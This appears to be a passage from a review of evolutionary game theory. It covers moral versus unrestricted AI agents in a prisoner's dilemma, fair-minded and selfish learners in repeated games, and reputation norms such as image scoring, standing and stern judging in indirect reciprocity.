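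A signal that binds whoever uses it prevents mimicry but leaves its users open to exploitation. Ao and Wu model people with hidden preferences who meet at random and act through AI agents. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation. Each person chooses either an unrestricted AI or a "moral" one that cannot defect, and their partner sees which. With T, R, P and S at 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a bonus of 3 for mutual cooperation, conditional cooperators without AI cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. With AI, some of them adopt the moral version whenever their share exceeds 1/6, and other conditional cooperators cooperate with them. If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, 60% of them adopt the moral AI. Conditional cooperators then average 1.16 and selfish people 1.80, compared with 1 for everyone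 without AI. Selfish people gain more because they keep unrestricted AIs and exploit those who cannot defect. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls towards 1/6, and use of the moral AI dies out. If people see their partner's AI only half the time, the decline stops sooner, at 1/3. Letting people refuse to interact can prevent the decline altogether. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses the moral AI and refuses to interact with anyone who has not, so even selfish people must adopt it and both types earn 3. But other equilibria still favour selfish people, and conditional cooperators do not out-earn them in any equilibrium.

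## What simulated learners show about unselfish aims in repeated games

The proofs about preferences mostly assume that people have already settled into an equilibrium. But a repeated game has many equilibria, and which one two people reach depends on how they adjust to each other.

In the earlier simulations of reciprocity, players kept a strategy until they copied someone else's or switched to a random one. Learners instead keep the same partner and change their own strategy bit by bit, whenever a change serves their aim. Selection then acts on the aim, as it did on preferences in the indirect evolutionary approach.

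### Selfish and fair-minded learners

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of learners with memory-one strategies. Each repeated game lasted 1,000 rounds on average, and both players started with random strategies. At each learning step, one player considered a slightly different strategy, with each probability of cooperating changed by at most 0.1, and adopted it only if it would serve their aim better against the partner's current strategy.

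A selfish learner adopts any change that raises their own payoff. McAvoy and colleagues compare this with a rule they call "fairness-mediated team learning". A learner who follows it mostly seeks a higher joint payoff when the two players earn similar amounts, and mostly seeks a smaller gap when they do not. If d is the gap between their average payoffs per round, the learner seeks a higher joint payoff with probability

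e^(−d²/2σ²)

and a smaller gap otherwise. The number σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. In the donation game it is 0.1, so these fair-minded learners seek a higher joint payoff 88% of the time when the gap is 0.05, 61% when it is 0.1 and only 1% when it is 0.3. They need to know how both players are doing, while selfish learners need to know only their own payoff. Neither has to know what the other is aiming for.

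With b = 2 and c = 1, McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs of each kind until neither player had changed strategy for 10,000 steps. About 6% of selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and nearly all the others in mutual defection. When one learner was fair-minded, more than 99% of pairs ended at or close to full cooperation.

### How one learner draws another out of defection

Two selfish learners who both always defect are stuck, because whoever starts to help lowers their own payoff and gets nothing back. A supplement to the 2021 preprint of *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* describes how a fair-minded learner and a selfish one escape mutual defection. The numbers below illustrate the steps for a fair-minded Alice, who responds only to the last move of a selfish Bob.

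At the start, Alice and Bob both earn 0. Since there is no gap between their payoffs, Alice tries to raise the joint payoff. If she starts cooperating after 5% of Bob's defections, she loses 0.05 per round and he gains 0.10, so the joint payoff rises and she adopts the change. Bob has no reason to change yet.

The gap is now 0.15, and Alice aims to reduce it in about two thirds of her revisions. She accepts changes that give Bob less for defecting, so she still helps a defector only a little.

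Meanwhile, her probability of cooperating after Bob cooperates has no effect on either payoff, because he never does. Each new strategy she considers changes all her probabilities at once, so this one changes at random when she adopts a strategy for other reasons. It may eventually rise high enough for Bob to gain from cooperating. Cooperating lowers his payoff by 1, and each extra time Alice cooperates raises it by 2, so he gains once she is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after he cooperates than after he defects.

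Suppose Alice now cooperates after 70% of Bob's cooperative moves and 5% of his defections. Each time Bob helps, he gives up 1 and gets back 1.3 on average, so he starts to adopt more cooperative strategies purely for his own benefit. If he came to cooperate in every round, he would earn 0.4 and Alice 1.3. Alice would then be ahead, and her concern for equality would lead her to return more of his help. Once she returns all of it, both earn 1.

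At that point Alice cannot do better on either of her aims. If Bob can still gain by defecting now and then, a gap opens between their payoffs and she changes her strategy again. Their strategies settle only when no small change to his would raise his payoff. In most runs, both players ended up always cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation, although their strategies otherwise varied widely.

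Both parts of Alice's aim are necessary. Learners who sought only a higher joint payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally, and selfish partners exploited them in most runs. Learners who sought only equality got it, but often with both sides defecting a lot. Seeking both equality and one's own payoff worked about as badly as plain selfishness.

These results are consistent with the proofs that hidden unselfish preferences cannot change how a stable population behaves. In every game that McAvoy and colleagues studied, two selfish players could also have sustained the payoffs that fair-minded pairs reached. The difference is that fair-minded learners are much more likely to reach those payoffs.

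### Which learners spread

To see which learning rule would evolve, McAvoy and colleagues treated the choice of rule as a game. Learners meet at random in a large population, and the share of each rule changes according to the replicator dynamics. The payoffs are what each kind of learner earns, on average, after a set number of learning steps with one partner. The researchers call this number the learning horizon.

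In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, selfish learning takes over if the horizon is shorter than about 20 steps. Fair-minded learners would do better if everyone were like them, but early on they give help that their selfish partners have not yet learned to return. Between about 20 and 60 steps, whichever rule starts out common enough takes over. Above about 60 steps, fair-minded learners spread from any starting share, including one in a thousand.

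Fair-minded learners spread even though, in every game studied, they earned no more on average than a selfish partner. They spread because, once learning is complete, a fair-minded learner earns nearly 1 with a selfish partner, while two selfish learners average less than 0.1. Tit-for-tat players spread among defectors for a similar reason.

The long-run figures also suggest that selection against selfish learners weakens as they become rare. By then almost all their partners are fair-minded and have led them to cooperate, so they earn almost as much as everyone else.

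The advantage depends on the game. The preprint gives the share of pairs that ended close to the highest joint payoff:

| Game | T, R, P, S | Two selfish learners | One selfish, one fair-minded | Favoured at long horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 6% | over 99% | Fair-minded |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns pays most | 9, 3, 0, −1 | 5% | over 99% | Fair-minded |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns pays least | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 3% | 20% | Fair-minded |
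| Stag hunt, taking turns beats mutual defection | 4, 5, 2, 1 | 63% | 90% | Fair-minded |
| Stag hunt, taking turns pays least | 3, 4, 2, 0 | 38% | 60% | Fair-minded |
| Snowdrift, mutual cooperation pays most | 4, 3, −1, 0 | 25% | 98% | Fair-minded |
| Snowdrift, taking turns pays most | 9, 3, −1, 0 | over 99% | over 99% | Almost neither |
| Hero game | 2, 1, 0, 3 | over 99% | over 99% | Almost neither |

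In the third row, a single cooperator lowers the joint payoff from 6 to 5. Alice would therefore have no reason to start helping, and a pair that reaches mutual defection stays there even if both learners are fair-minded. Fair-minded pairs still do better than selfish pairs because they are less likely to reach mutual defection from random starting strategies.

In the last two games, snowdrift and hero, selfish pairs already reach the highest joint payoff. In the hero game, the players do best by making different moves, and the one who cooperates gets more. Selfish pairs often divide the payoff unequally, with one player always cooperating and the other always defecting. Adding a fair-minded learner raises the share of equal outcomes from 22% to over 99% in the snowdrift game and from 32% to over 99% in the hero game. However, selection depends on a rule's average payoff, and a selfish learner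 who is equally likely to get the good or bad role loses nothing on average. At short horizons, selfish learning wins in all eight games.

### How strong the result is

McAvoy and colleagues tuned the tolerance for inequality (σ) separately for each game, usually picking the value that earned fair-minded learners the most against selfish partners. This gave the fair-minded learners an advantage, but the researchers report similar results with σ = 0.25 in all their main examples.

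The long horizon is a more serious limitation. Players can revise their strategies after each repeated game, so 60 steps, taken literally, mean about 60,000 rounds with the same partner. The model also counts only what learners earn at the end of the horizon, not what they lost before then. The time needed could be shorter in a structured population, where players interact mostly with a few neighbours, because fair-minded learners do especially well with each other.

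The selfish learners are also short-sighted. They reject any change that doesn't benefit them against the partner's current strategy, even if it would soon lead the partner to cooperate. A self-interested person who could see further ahead might make the same early sacrifices as Alice for entirely selfish reasons. Programs that anticipate how a partner will learn exist, but they need a lot of information about the partner. The simulations therefore show that a concern for joint payoffs and equality can substitute for foresight, but not that it outperforms every form of self-interest.

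Finally, only two rules compete, though the preprint describes another that takes advantage of selfish learners. Its users try to earn twice as much as their partner, and raise the joint payoff once they do. Against selfish learners they average 1.18 and their partners 0.59, so a newcomer with this rule would earn more in a selfish population than a fair-minded newcomer, who gets about 1. Two of these extortionate learners can both reach their target only if neither earns more than 0, so the rule would probably do badly once it became common. These results don't show how it would do against fair-minded learners, or whether someone could exploit fair-minded learners by taking only slightly more than an equal share, since at a gap of 0.05 they try to restore equality in only 12% of their revisions.

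One extension suggests that the benefits aren't limited to learning in pairs. In a simulated population of 100, players copied each other's strategies, with small errors, when doing so served their aim. Both selfish and fair-minded players earned more as the share of fair-minded players grew, and a selfish player would always have gained by becoming fair-minded. In this setting, successful strategies can pass between the two types, so selfish players also benefit directly from what fair-minded players discover.

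### When cooperation itself becomes rewarding

McAvoy and colleagues chose the unselfish rule in advance. Others have asked which motives would evolve from a wider range.

Akçay, Van Cleve and colleagues (2009), in *A theory for the evolution of other-regard integrating proximate and ultimate perspectives*, modelled individuals who adjust their behaviour to each other in pursuit of inherited objectives. They found that a motive to increase a partner's payoff as well as one's own can be evolutionarily stable without kinship or any special group structure. Such a motive evolves more easily when the interaction and the objectives are both synergistic.

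Someone who values the product of the two payoffs has a synergistic objective. Raising the partner's payoff by 1 adds 2 to the product if their own payoff is 2, and 6 if it is 6. The better the partner treats them, the more they want to give back. In the example that McAvoy and colleagues describe from this work, two individuals share resources, and when one shares more, this leads the other to share more. The resulting level of sharing lasts only because both have come to care about each other. Fair-minded learners, in contrast, reach outcomes that selfish players could also have sustained. McAvoy and colleagues class this model among those in which partners can, at least implicitly, see each other's motives.

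Dridi and Akçay (2018), in *Learning to Cooperate*, used a simpler kind of learning that is closer to how animals behave. Their learners repeat actions that feel rewarding and avoid actions that feel punishing. Each individual inherits four numbers that set how good or bad it finds mutual cooperation, being exploited, exploiting its partner and mutual defection. Two partners can settle permanently on one of these outcomes only if both find it rewarding. Their actual payoffs from a repeated donation game determine how many offspring they have.

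The first comparison covered four types of learner. "Selfish" learners find it rewarding to defect, whatever the partner does. They were never evolutionarily stable, because "realistic" learners, who find positive material payoffs rewarding and negative ones unpleasant, could always invade. Realistic learners defect against selfish ones but sometimes learn to cooperate with each other. "Other-regarding" learners, who find it rewarding to cooperate even when exploited, lost to each of the other types in pairwise competition and survived only in mixtures that included realistic learners. "Manipulators", who find an interaction rewarding only when the partner cooperates, could be stable under some conditions.

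Dridi and Akçay then let all four numbers evolve freely in simulated populations of 2,000, with 150 rounds per pair. Two broad kinds of learner did well. Conditional cooperators liked mutual cooperation and disliked being exploited, while selfish learners liked defecting and disliked cooperating. Selfish learners accounted for roughly 15% to 20% of the time at every ratio of benefit to cost, and at high ratios they were the most common single type. Cooperation still became more common as the ratio rose, because several types of conditional cooperator did well at once.

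Cutting the game to 50 rounds made little difference. With only 10 rounds, selfish learners were the most common type at every ratio, because conditional cooperators did not have time to learn to defect against them. The short-horizon result of McAvoy and colleagues has a similar cause, since an aim that works by changing how two partners behave needs enough time with the same partner.

In another version, a formula with three evolving weights determined learners' feelings from both players' payoffs. When the benefit was large enough relative to the cost, a synergistic regard for the partner evolved. Learners also retained some dislike of inequality and, other things being equal, of the partner's success. This regard did not make mutual cooperation more common. Many learners now found all four outcomes rewarding, so pairs could settle on any of them, and often one partner helped while the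 other did not.

### Mistaken beliefs

Learning can also favour altruists by leaving selfish people misinformed. *On the Evolution of Preferences* (Gamba, 2011) gives an example in which people cannot see each other's motives and learn only from the moves their partners actually make.

Two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. If the first player stops, they get 1 and the second player gets 0. If the first player continues and the second stops, the payoffs are 0 and 2. If both continue, the first player chooses again, and stopping gives 3 and 1 while continuing gives 2 and 4. Altruists want the highest joint payoff, so they always continue. Selfish players expect others to stop, so they stop at their first opportunity and never find out what would have happened if they had continued.

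If each person is equally likely to play either role and altruists make up a share q of the population, altruists average 3q and selfish people 0.5 + q. Altruists therefore spread once they exceed a quarter of the population. But this result depends on selfish people never experimenting. Among altruists, who earn 3 on average, a selfish person with accurate beliefs would stop only at the last decision and earn 3.5.

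### Why not inherit the action itself?

Selection could directly build in whatever behaviour it favours, without a motive or any learning. A born reciprocator would not need 60 steps to learn to reciprocate. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022) examine this objection in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, using one-shot games like the effort game discussed earlier, in which each partner's effort raises the return on the other's.

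When everyone must act on a visible preference, the stable altruists each put in 4.5 and earn 16.88. If someone can instead inherit the rule "always put in 4.5", they also earn 16.88 with an altruist, so selection does not keep the rule out. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, in a class of games including this one, neither altruists nor people with fixed actions are evolutionarily stable in the strict sense when fixed actions can be inherited.

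If working out the best response lowers a player's payoff even slightly, people who always put in 4.5 replace the altruists, because they avoid that penalty. But without altruists to respond to it, an effort of 4.5 is too high. Someone who always puts in 4.125 earns 17.02 against it, and lower efforts keep earning more until everyone puts in 4, as selfish players would. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, with such a penalty, always playing the selfish equilibrium is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in a single game of this class.

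They reply that individuals face many games in a lifetime. Someone who relies on fixed actions needs a separate one for each game, and learning each action and recognising when to use it may be costly. A single motive can guide behaviour in every game. Let e be the cost of each separate action, or of having a motive, and r the cost of working out a best response. With two games, two fixed actions cost 2e and one motive costs e + r. The motive is better only if the saving, e − r, exceeds what the individual loses by not tailoring their behaviour to each game.

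DiGiovanni and colleagues tested this in simulated populations of ten that played two versions of the effort game. In each round, nearly everyone switched to the best response to a randomly chosen member of the population. When e was high enough, a general motive took over. The motive was altruistic if, in one of the games, one partner's effort strongly raised the return on the other's, and spiteful if it strongly lowered that return. If the effect was weak, the motive was close to self-interest. If the two games were almost identical, using a single fixed action for both carried an even smaller penalty.

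The kind of motive that evolves can matter more for everyone's welfare than whether one evolves at all. In one set of simulations, effort raised the return on the partner's effort in some games and lowered it just as strongly in the rest. When effort lowered the return in 90% of games, a general motive left the population with close to the lowest total payoff found at any value of e.

Penalties for complexity also weaken the earlier argument that visible preferences make stable outcomes efficient. The newcomers in that argument have to treat residents and one another differently, which takes extra mental work. If that work reduces their payoffs at all, rare newcomers earn less than residents who always play the selfish equilibrium, and they die out before they can benefit from meeting each other.

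How much the reply explains depends on the size of the costs. DiGiovanni and colleagues set e to roughly the smallest value that reliably produced a general motive, typically 0.001 or 0.002. That is less than 1% of what selfish players earn when neither's effort affects the other's return, but 100 to 200 times r. They acknowledge that this ratio might look unrealistic, but argue that the ability to work out a best response is mostly a one-off investment, while the costs of separate habits keep adding up. Their players also see each other's motives and fixed actions, so the result doesn't explain how altruism could survive when motives are hidden.

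With fair-minded learning, too, a single aim can replace separate rules for different games, even when players cannot see each other's motives. The same aim led pairs of learners to cooperate steadily in the donation game and to take turns in games where that earned them more. No single fixed strategy, such as tit-for-tat, would do both. But McAvoy and colleagues did not subtract anything from the learners' payoffs for the effort of tracking two payoffs instead of one.

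## What models of reputation show about helping strangers

Fair-minded learners needed dozens of revisions with one partner, and tit-for-tat players need at least a second meeting, but strangers who meet only once have neither. Helping a stranger can still benefit the helper if other people find out about it, because someone who refuses to help today may need help from one of those people tomorrow. The biologist Richard Alexander named this indirect reciprocity and argued that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity.

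Most models build on the donation game and repeat three steps:

1. A donor meets a random recipient, looks at the recipient's reputation, and helps or refuses. The rule for this choice is the donor's strategy.
2. An observer judges the donor's act as good or bad. The rule for this judgment is the social norm.
3. The judgment spreads, and the people who meet the donor next act on it.

Under public assessment, everyone hears and accepts the same judgment. The strategy of most interest is that of discriminators, who help people with a good reputation and refuse people with a bad one. For helping to last, discriminators must out-earn both defectors and unconditional cooperators. Unconditional cooperators would otherwise become common and let defectors back in, as they do among tit-for-tat players.

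### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave each of 100 simulated players a public score that started at zero, rose by one when the player helped and fell by one when the player refused. Each player inherited a number k and helped anyone whose score was at least k, so players with a very low k helped everyone and those with a very high k helped no one. Each act of help added ten times as much to the recipient's payoff as it took from the helper's. Players averaged only 2.5 interactions per generation, so partners almost never returned each other's favours. In one run without mutation, the only players left after 166 generations had k = 0, meaning they helped anyone whose score was not negative.

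To find the conditions for this, Nowak and Sigmund reduced the score to a player's last act as a donor. Donors know a recipient's score with probability q and help when they do not know it. Suppose nearly everyone discriminates. Refusing to help saves c. In a long game, the refuser will need help once, on average, before next acting as a donor, and a donor who knows about the refusal will turn them down. The expected loss is qb, so helping pays when

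q > c/b.

The chance of knowing a stranger's reputation, q, plays the same role here as the chance of meeting again does in direct reciprocity. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation can persist only if q exceeds one third. If the game may end, it must also last more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds on average, where each player is either a donor or a recipient in a round. This threshold is 2 rounds when donors know every recipient's reputation, 5 when they know half of them and 11 when they know 40%.

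Population size matters because it affects what people know. When about ten random onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. The number of interactions per player was the same in all three. (Theorems about record-keeping deal with populations of unlimited size.)

Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, showed that it also matters which information is missing. If observers miss some acts and reputations stay unchanged until the next observed act, the conditions for cooperation do not change. When observers see only half of all acts, each judgment lasts twice as long, which exactly offsets there being half as many judgments. Cooperation becomes harder when donors cannot find out a recipient's reputation and help by default, because a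 bad reputation then harms its holder less. If these donors can only help or refuse, cooperation again requires q > c/b. Norms that require donors to give up some of their own payoff to punish people with bad reputations can sustain cooperation under a wider range of conditions.

### The cost of refusing a bad person

Image scoring protects discriminators from defectors but not from unconditional cooperators. Once the defectors have gone, everyone has a good score and both remaining types help everyone, so their shares drift at random. Nowak and Sigmund worked out what happens when defectors return. In a two-round version with b = 3 and c = 1, defectors fail at once if discriminators make up more than two thirds of the population. Between one half and two thirds, defectors spread for a while at the expense of unconditional cooperators, then die out and leave discriminators more common than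 before. Below one half, defectors take over. Frequent invasions therefore protect cooperation by keeping discriminators common, much as frequent mutation protects reciprocators in large populations.

Mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose a discriminator meets someone who has a bad score because of a mistake. Refusing to help saves the discriminator 1, but it also gives them a bad score, so they lose 3 the next time they need help from another discriminator. Leimar and Hammerstein objected in 2001 that self-interested players would look after their own score and ignore the recipient's.

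The objection holds at any mix of types, because discriminators cannot out-earn both unconditional cooperators and defectors. If discriminators make up a share x of the population, a good score is worth bx. When bx is greater than c, helping brings a net gain whatever the recipient's score, so unconditional cooperators earn more than discriminators. When bx is less than c, helping always brings a net loss, so defectors earn more. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, concluded that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once players make errors, but that a rule called standing can.

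In 1986 the economist Robert Sugden described a rule for judging reputation, called standing. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it by refusing to help someone else in good standing, but not by refusing someone in bad standing. An observer has to know the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's act to apply the rule.

In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare four norms that differ only in how observers judge a donor who meets someone with a bad reputation. Under all four, helping a good recipient earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation. The table applies their formulas to the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Donors who mean to help fail 2% of the time, and observers assign the wrong reputation 2% of the time. Nearly everyone discriminates, meaning they try to help only recipients with good reputations.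 Each player is a donor once and a recipient once per round.

| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | People with a good name | Discriminators earn | A rare unconditional cooperator earns | A rare defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad | 34% | 0.66 | 1.84 | 0.06 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 34% | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 96% | 1.88 | 1.85 | 0.17 |
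| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% | 1.88 | 1.74 | 0.17 |

Under scoring and shunning, bad names spread because anyone who refuses to help a person with a bad name gets one too. An error rate of 2% leaves two thirds of discriminators with a bad name. Under scoring, unconditional cooperators avoid this because they help everyone, and they spread until discriminators make up 35% of the population. At that point a defector earns exactly as much as everyone else, so selection no longer keeps defectors out. Under shunning, discriminators out-earn both unconditional cooperators and defectors, but they rarely help anyone. Under simple standing and stern judging, they out-earn both and help nearly all the time.

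### The leading eight

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004) searched systematically for norms that sustain cooperation. They considered 16 strategies, which can depend on the reputations of both donor and recipient, and 256 norms, which can depend on both reputations and on the donor's act. Only eight of the 4,096 combinations kept cooperation high and were evolutionarily stable in the donation game. These became known as the "leading eight".

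Under all of the leading eight, donors keep a good name by helping good recipients and lose it by refusing them. A good donor may refuse a bad recipient without blame, and a bad donor can regain a good name by helping a good recipient. The eight differ in how they judge three cases: a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses one. The table shows a donor's new reputation under image scoring and under three of the eight, taken from the full list in Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*.

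| What the donor does | Image scoring | Standing | Consistent standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good donor refuses good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Good donor refuses bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Good |
| Good donor helps bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Bad donor helps bad recipient | Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good |

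Suppose Alice has a good name and meets Bob, who has a bad one. If she refuses to help him, she loses nothing and keeps her good name under both standing and stern judging. If she helps him, she loses 1 unit of payoff. She loses nothing more under standing, because she keeps her good name, but under stern judging she gets a bad name and the next donor refuses her, which brings her total loss to 4. Discriminators out-earn unconditional cooperators under both norms, but by more under stern judging.

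Ohtsuki and Iwasa's results apply when errors are rare. Glynatsi and colleagues derived exact conditions for any error rate by calculating how much a good name is worth in the long run. Helping pays when this value, multiplied by the increase in the chance of getting a good name, exceeds c. Under stern judging, a good name is worth b, because it secures one act of help before the next judgment replaces it. Let μ be the chance that an observer assigns the wrong reputation, μₑ the chance that a donor who means to help fails to, and ε the chance that a refusal passes for help. Stern judging is then stable if and only if

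b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)].

If all three error rates are 10%, the benefit must be at least 1.54 times the cost. At 20% it must be at least 2.6 times, and at 25% at least 3.6 times, so cooperation with b = 3 and c = 1 would fail at 25%. Simple standing has the same limit. Of the leading eight, a norm called staying tolerates the most error. Under staying, a donor with a bad name cannot improve it by any act toward another bad person, so a bad name lasts longer and people have more reason to avoid one.

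Glynatsi and colleagues also describe norms under which every strategy earns the same. One is a generous form of scoring, in which observers forgive a fixed share of refusals. Without errors, that share is 1 − c/b, or two thirds in the example. Discriminators, defectors and unconditional cooperators then earn the same, so their frequencies can drift. The same share is the limit on forgiveness for generous tit-for-tat in a long game.

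### One moral system for several games

*Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, October 2026) extended the search beyond the donation game. In their model, two players act at the same time and an observer judges both. A norm can depend on both players' reputations and actions, which gives 65,536 norms. Combined with the 16 strategies, these make 1,048,576 moral systems. They tested each system in prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts in which steady cooperation yields the highest joint payoff.

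With error rates of 2%, 1,024 systems clearly stood out as both highly cooperative and highly stable. All of them combine a discriminating strategy with what Peña and colleagues call a consistent norm. Under a consistent norm, observers give a good reputation to exactly those players who do what the strategy prescribes, as long as the partner is also following it. Reputations then distinguish the strategy's users from everyone else, so users can direct their help to one another. Under an inconsistent norm, some newcomers get a good reputation at least as often as the residents do.

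Of the leading eight, only stern judging and consistent standing meet this condition. All eight are stable in every prisoner's dilemma that Peña and colleagues consider, but weaknesses appear in the other games.

In one version of the stag hunt, a player earns 5 if both cooperate, 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both defect, and 1 for cooperating with a defector. When a player with a good reputation meets one with a bad reputation, the first defects and the second cooperates under the leading eight strategies, so the first earns 4. An unconditional cooperator in the first player's place would earn 5. Under the standing rule, observers approve of cooperating with someone who has a bad reputation, so unconditional cooperators spread. Under consistent standing, observers disapprove, and the unconditional cooperator's next partner defects. The unconditional cooperator then earns 5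 and 1 over the two rounds, while a resident, who follows consistent standing, earns 4 and 5.

Stern judging fails in some snowdrift games. Suppose T, R, S and P are 5, 4.5, 3 and 0, and two players with bad reputations meet. Stern judging requires both to defect, which gives each of them 0 and a good reputation, followed by 4.5 in the next round. A newcomer who cooperates instead gets 3. Observers disapprove, so the next partner defects, but the newcomer cooperates again, which earns another 3 and restores the newcomer's good reputation. Over the two rounds, the newcomer earns 6 and a resident earns 4.5.

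The newcomer is a "contrite discriminator", who cooperates with anyone while in bad standing. Consistent standing has this rule built in. If contrite discriminators are the residents in the same game, two of them in bad standing cooperate and each get 4.5 in each of the next two rounds, for a total of 9. Someone who defects instead gets 5 and then 3, for a total of 8.

Peña and colleagues proved that this holds generally when players always act as they intend and errors of judgment are very rare. They began with 114,688 systems whose users nearly always cooperate and have good reputations. Of these, 12,800 resist defectors in every game, and 4,608 of those also resist unconditional cooperators. Only 256 resist every other strategy, and each pairs the contrite discriminator with a consistent norm. Consistent standing is the only one of the leading eight norms that appears in these 256 systems.

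In one of the less familiar consistent systems, players with a bad reputation defect against everyone, and observers restore their good reputation for doing so. Peña and colleagues compare this to honour cultures, in which people retaliate when insulted. The system is stable in all the snowdrift games and stag hunts but not in all the prisoner's dilemmas.

These proofs and searches hold the norm fixed and test only new ways of acting under it. When assessment is public, a lone dissenter's opinions do not affect anyone's reputation, so the results cannot show how a population would adopt a consistent norm.

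### Judging people in groups

Donors sometimes have to decide whether to help a whole group. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which each member can contribute 1 to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor greater than 1 but smaller than the group size, and everyone gets an equal share. With three members and a factor of 2, each gains 1 if all contribute. A member who withholds while the other two contribute gains 1.33.

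With error rates of 2%, Wei and colleagues found 656 stable combinations of norm and cooperative strategy for this game. Only 128 remained stable when they lowered the factor to 1.1, and only 24 at 1.02. The 128 share a rule that Wei and colleagues summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Every member contributes when all the others in the group have good reputations. When exactly one of the others has a bad reputation, a member with a good reputation withholds, and observers approve of this. In each of these combinations, the residents out-earn rare defectors and rare unconditional contributors.

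Stability does not guarantee that a population reaches cooperation. In a donation game, the share of people with good reputations settles at the same level wherever it starts. In groups of three, 12 of the 128 combinations can also settle in a state where almost everyone has a bad reputation. People may then need group members with good reputations to regain their own, and there are too few of them. Wei and colleagues found that this state disappears unless observers wrongly assign bad reputations much more often than good ones.

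The rule also becomes more demanding as groups grow. Wei and colleagues examined groups of three and four. If 4% of people have a bad reputation, a member of a group of three will find that both others have good reputations 92% of the time. In a group of 20, all 19 others will have good reputations 46% of the time, so members who refused to contribute whenever anyone else in the group had a bad reputation would withhold more often than they contributed.

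### When people disagree about who is good

All these results assume public assessment. Under private assessment, people form their own opinions. As *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains, people may disagree because they see different acts or misread the same one, and a disagreement about one person then changes how they judge everyone who deals with that person.

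Suppose Alice misreads an act and decides that Bob is bad, while everyone else thinks he is good. Carol helps Bob. Under stern judging, everyone else approves of Carol, but Alice now thinks Carol is bad too. If Alice then refuses to help Bob, everyone else concludes that Alice is bad.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of the leading eight become unstable when people make such perception errors. Even when one of the eight evolves, cooperation can fall considerably if errors are common.

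For stern judging, a short calculation shows how far the damage goes. Let everyone discriminate and watch every act, and let each observer independently reach the wrong judgment with probability e. Leaving errors aside, an observer approves of a donor exactly when the two of them have the same opinion of the recipient. Two observers therefore agree about the donor exactly when they agree about the recipient. If they agree about the recipient with probability A, they agree about the donor with probability

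½ + (1 − 2e)²(A − ½).

Whether two people agree on a judgment depends on whether they agreed on earlier ones, so errors gradually reduce agreement. With e = 2%, the amount by which agreement exceeds one half shrinks by 8% with each judgment. Eventually, two people agree only half the time, and half of all opinions are bad. Discriminators then help half the time and earn 1 on average. Defectors also receive help half the time but give none, so they average 1.5. Unconditional cooperators average 0.5, so discriminators still out-earn them, but defectors out-earn both.

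Murase and Hilbe (2024) proved in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if people's opinions are statistically independent. Helping Bob then has the same effect on Alice's reputation whether she thinks he is good or bad, because her opinion of him doesn't help her predict how others will judge her. If that effect is worth more than c, she should help everyone, and if it is worth less, she should help no one. Discriminators therefore cannot out-earn both those who always help and those who never do, just as they could not under image scoring. Stable cooperation requires bringing opinions closer together or stopping errors from creating disagreements.

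### Four repairs and their prices

Observers can use a norm that works even when they disagree. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) showed that simple standing can be stable under private assessment, but stern judging cannot. Under simple standing, all observers judge anyone who helps as good, whatever they think of the recipient, so each act of help restores agreement about the helper. With an error rate of 2% and no slips, about 96% of opinions remain good.

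The drawback is weaker protection against unconditional cooperators. When errors are rare, about half of a discriminator's refusals rest on a private mistake, so nearly everyone else disapproves of them, and the other half are refusals to help people whom nearly everyone thinks bad. On average, two refusals therefore save a discriminator 2c but lose it one act of help, worth b. Discriminators out-earn unconditional cooperators only if b is less than about 2c. With b = 3 and c = 1, discriminators average 1.92, unconditional cooperators 1.94 and defectors 0.17. Slips widen the range in which discriminators out-earn both rivals, because there are then more people whom everyone agrees to refuse.

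The leading eight also differ in how quickly they recover from a single disagreement, according to *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, which replaces the two labels with a continuous scale.

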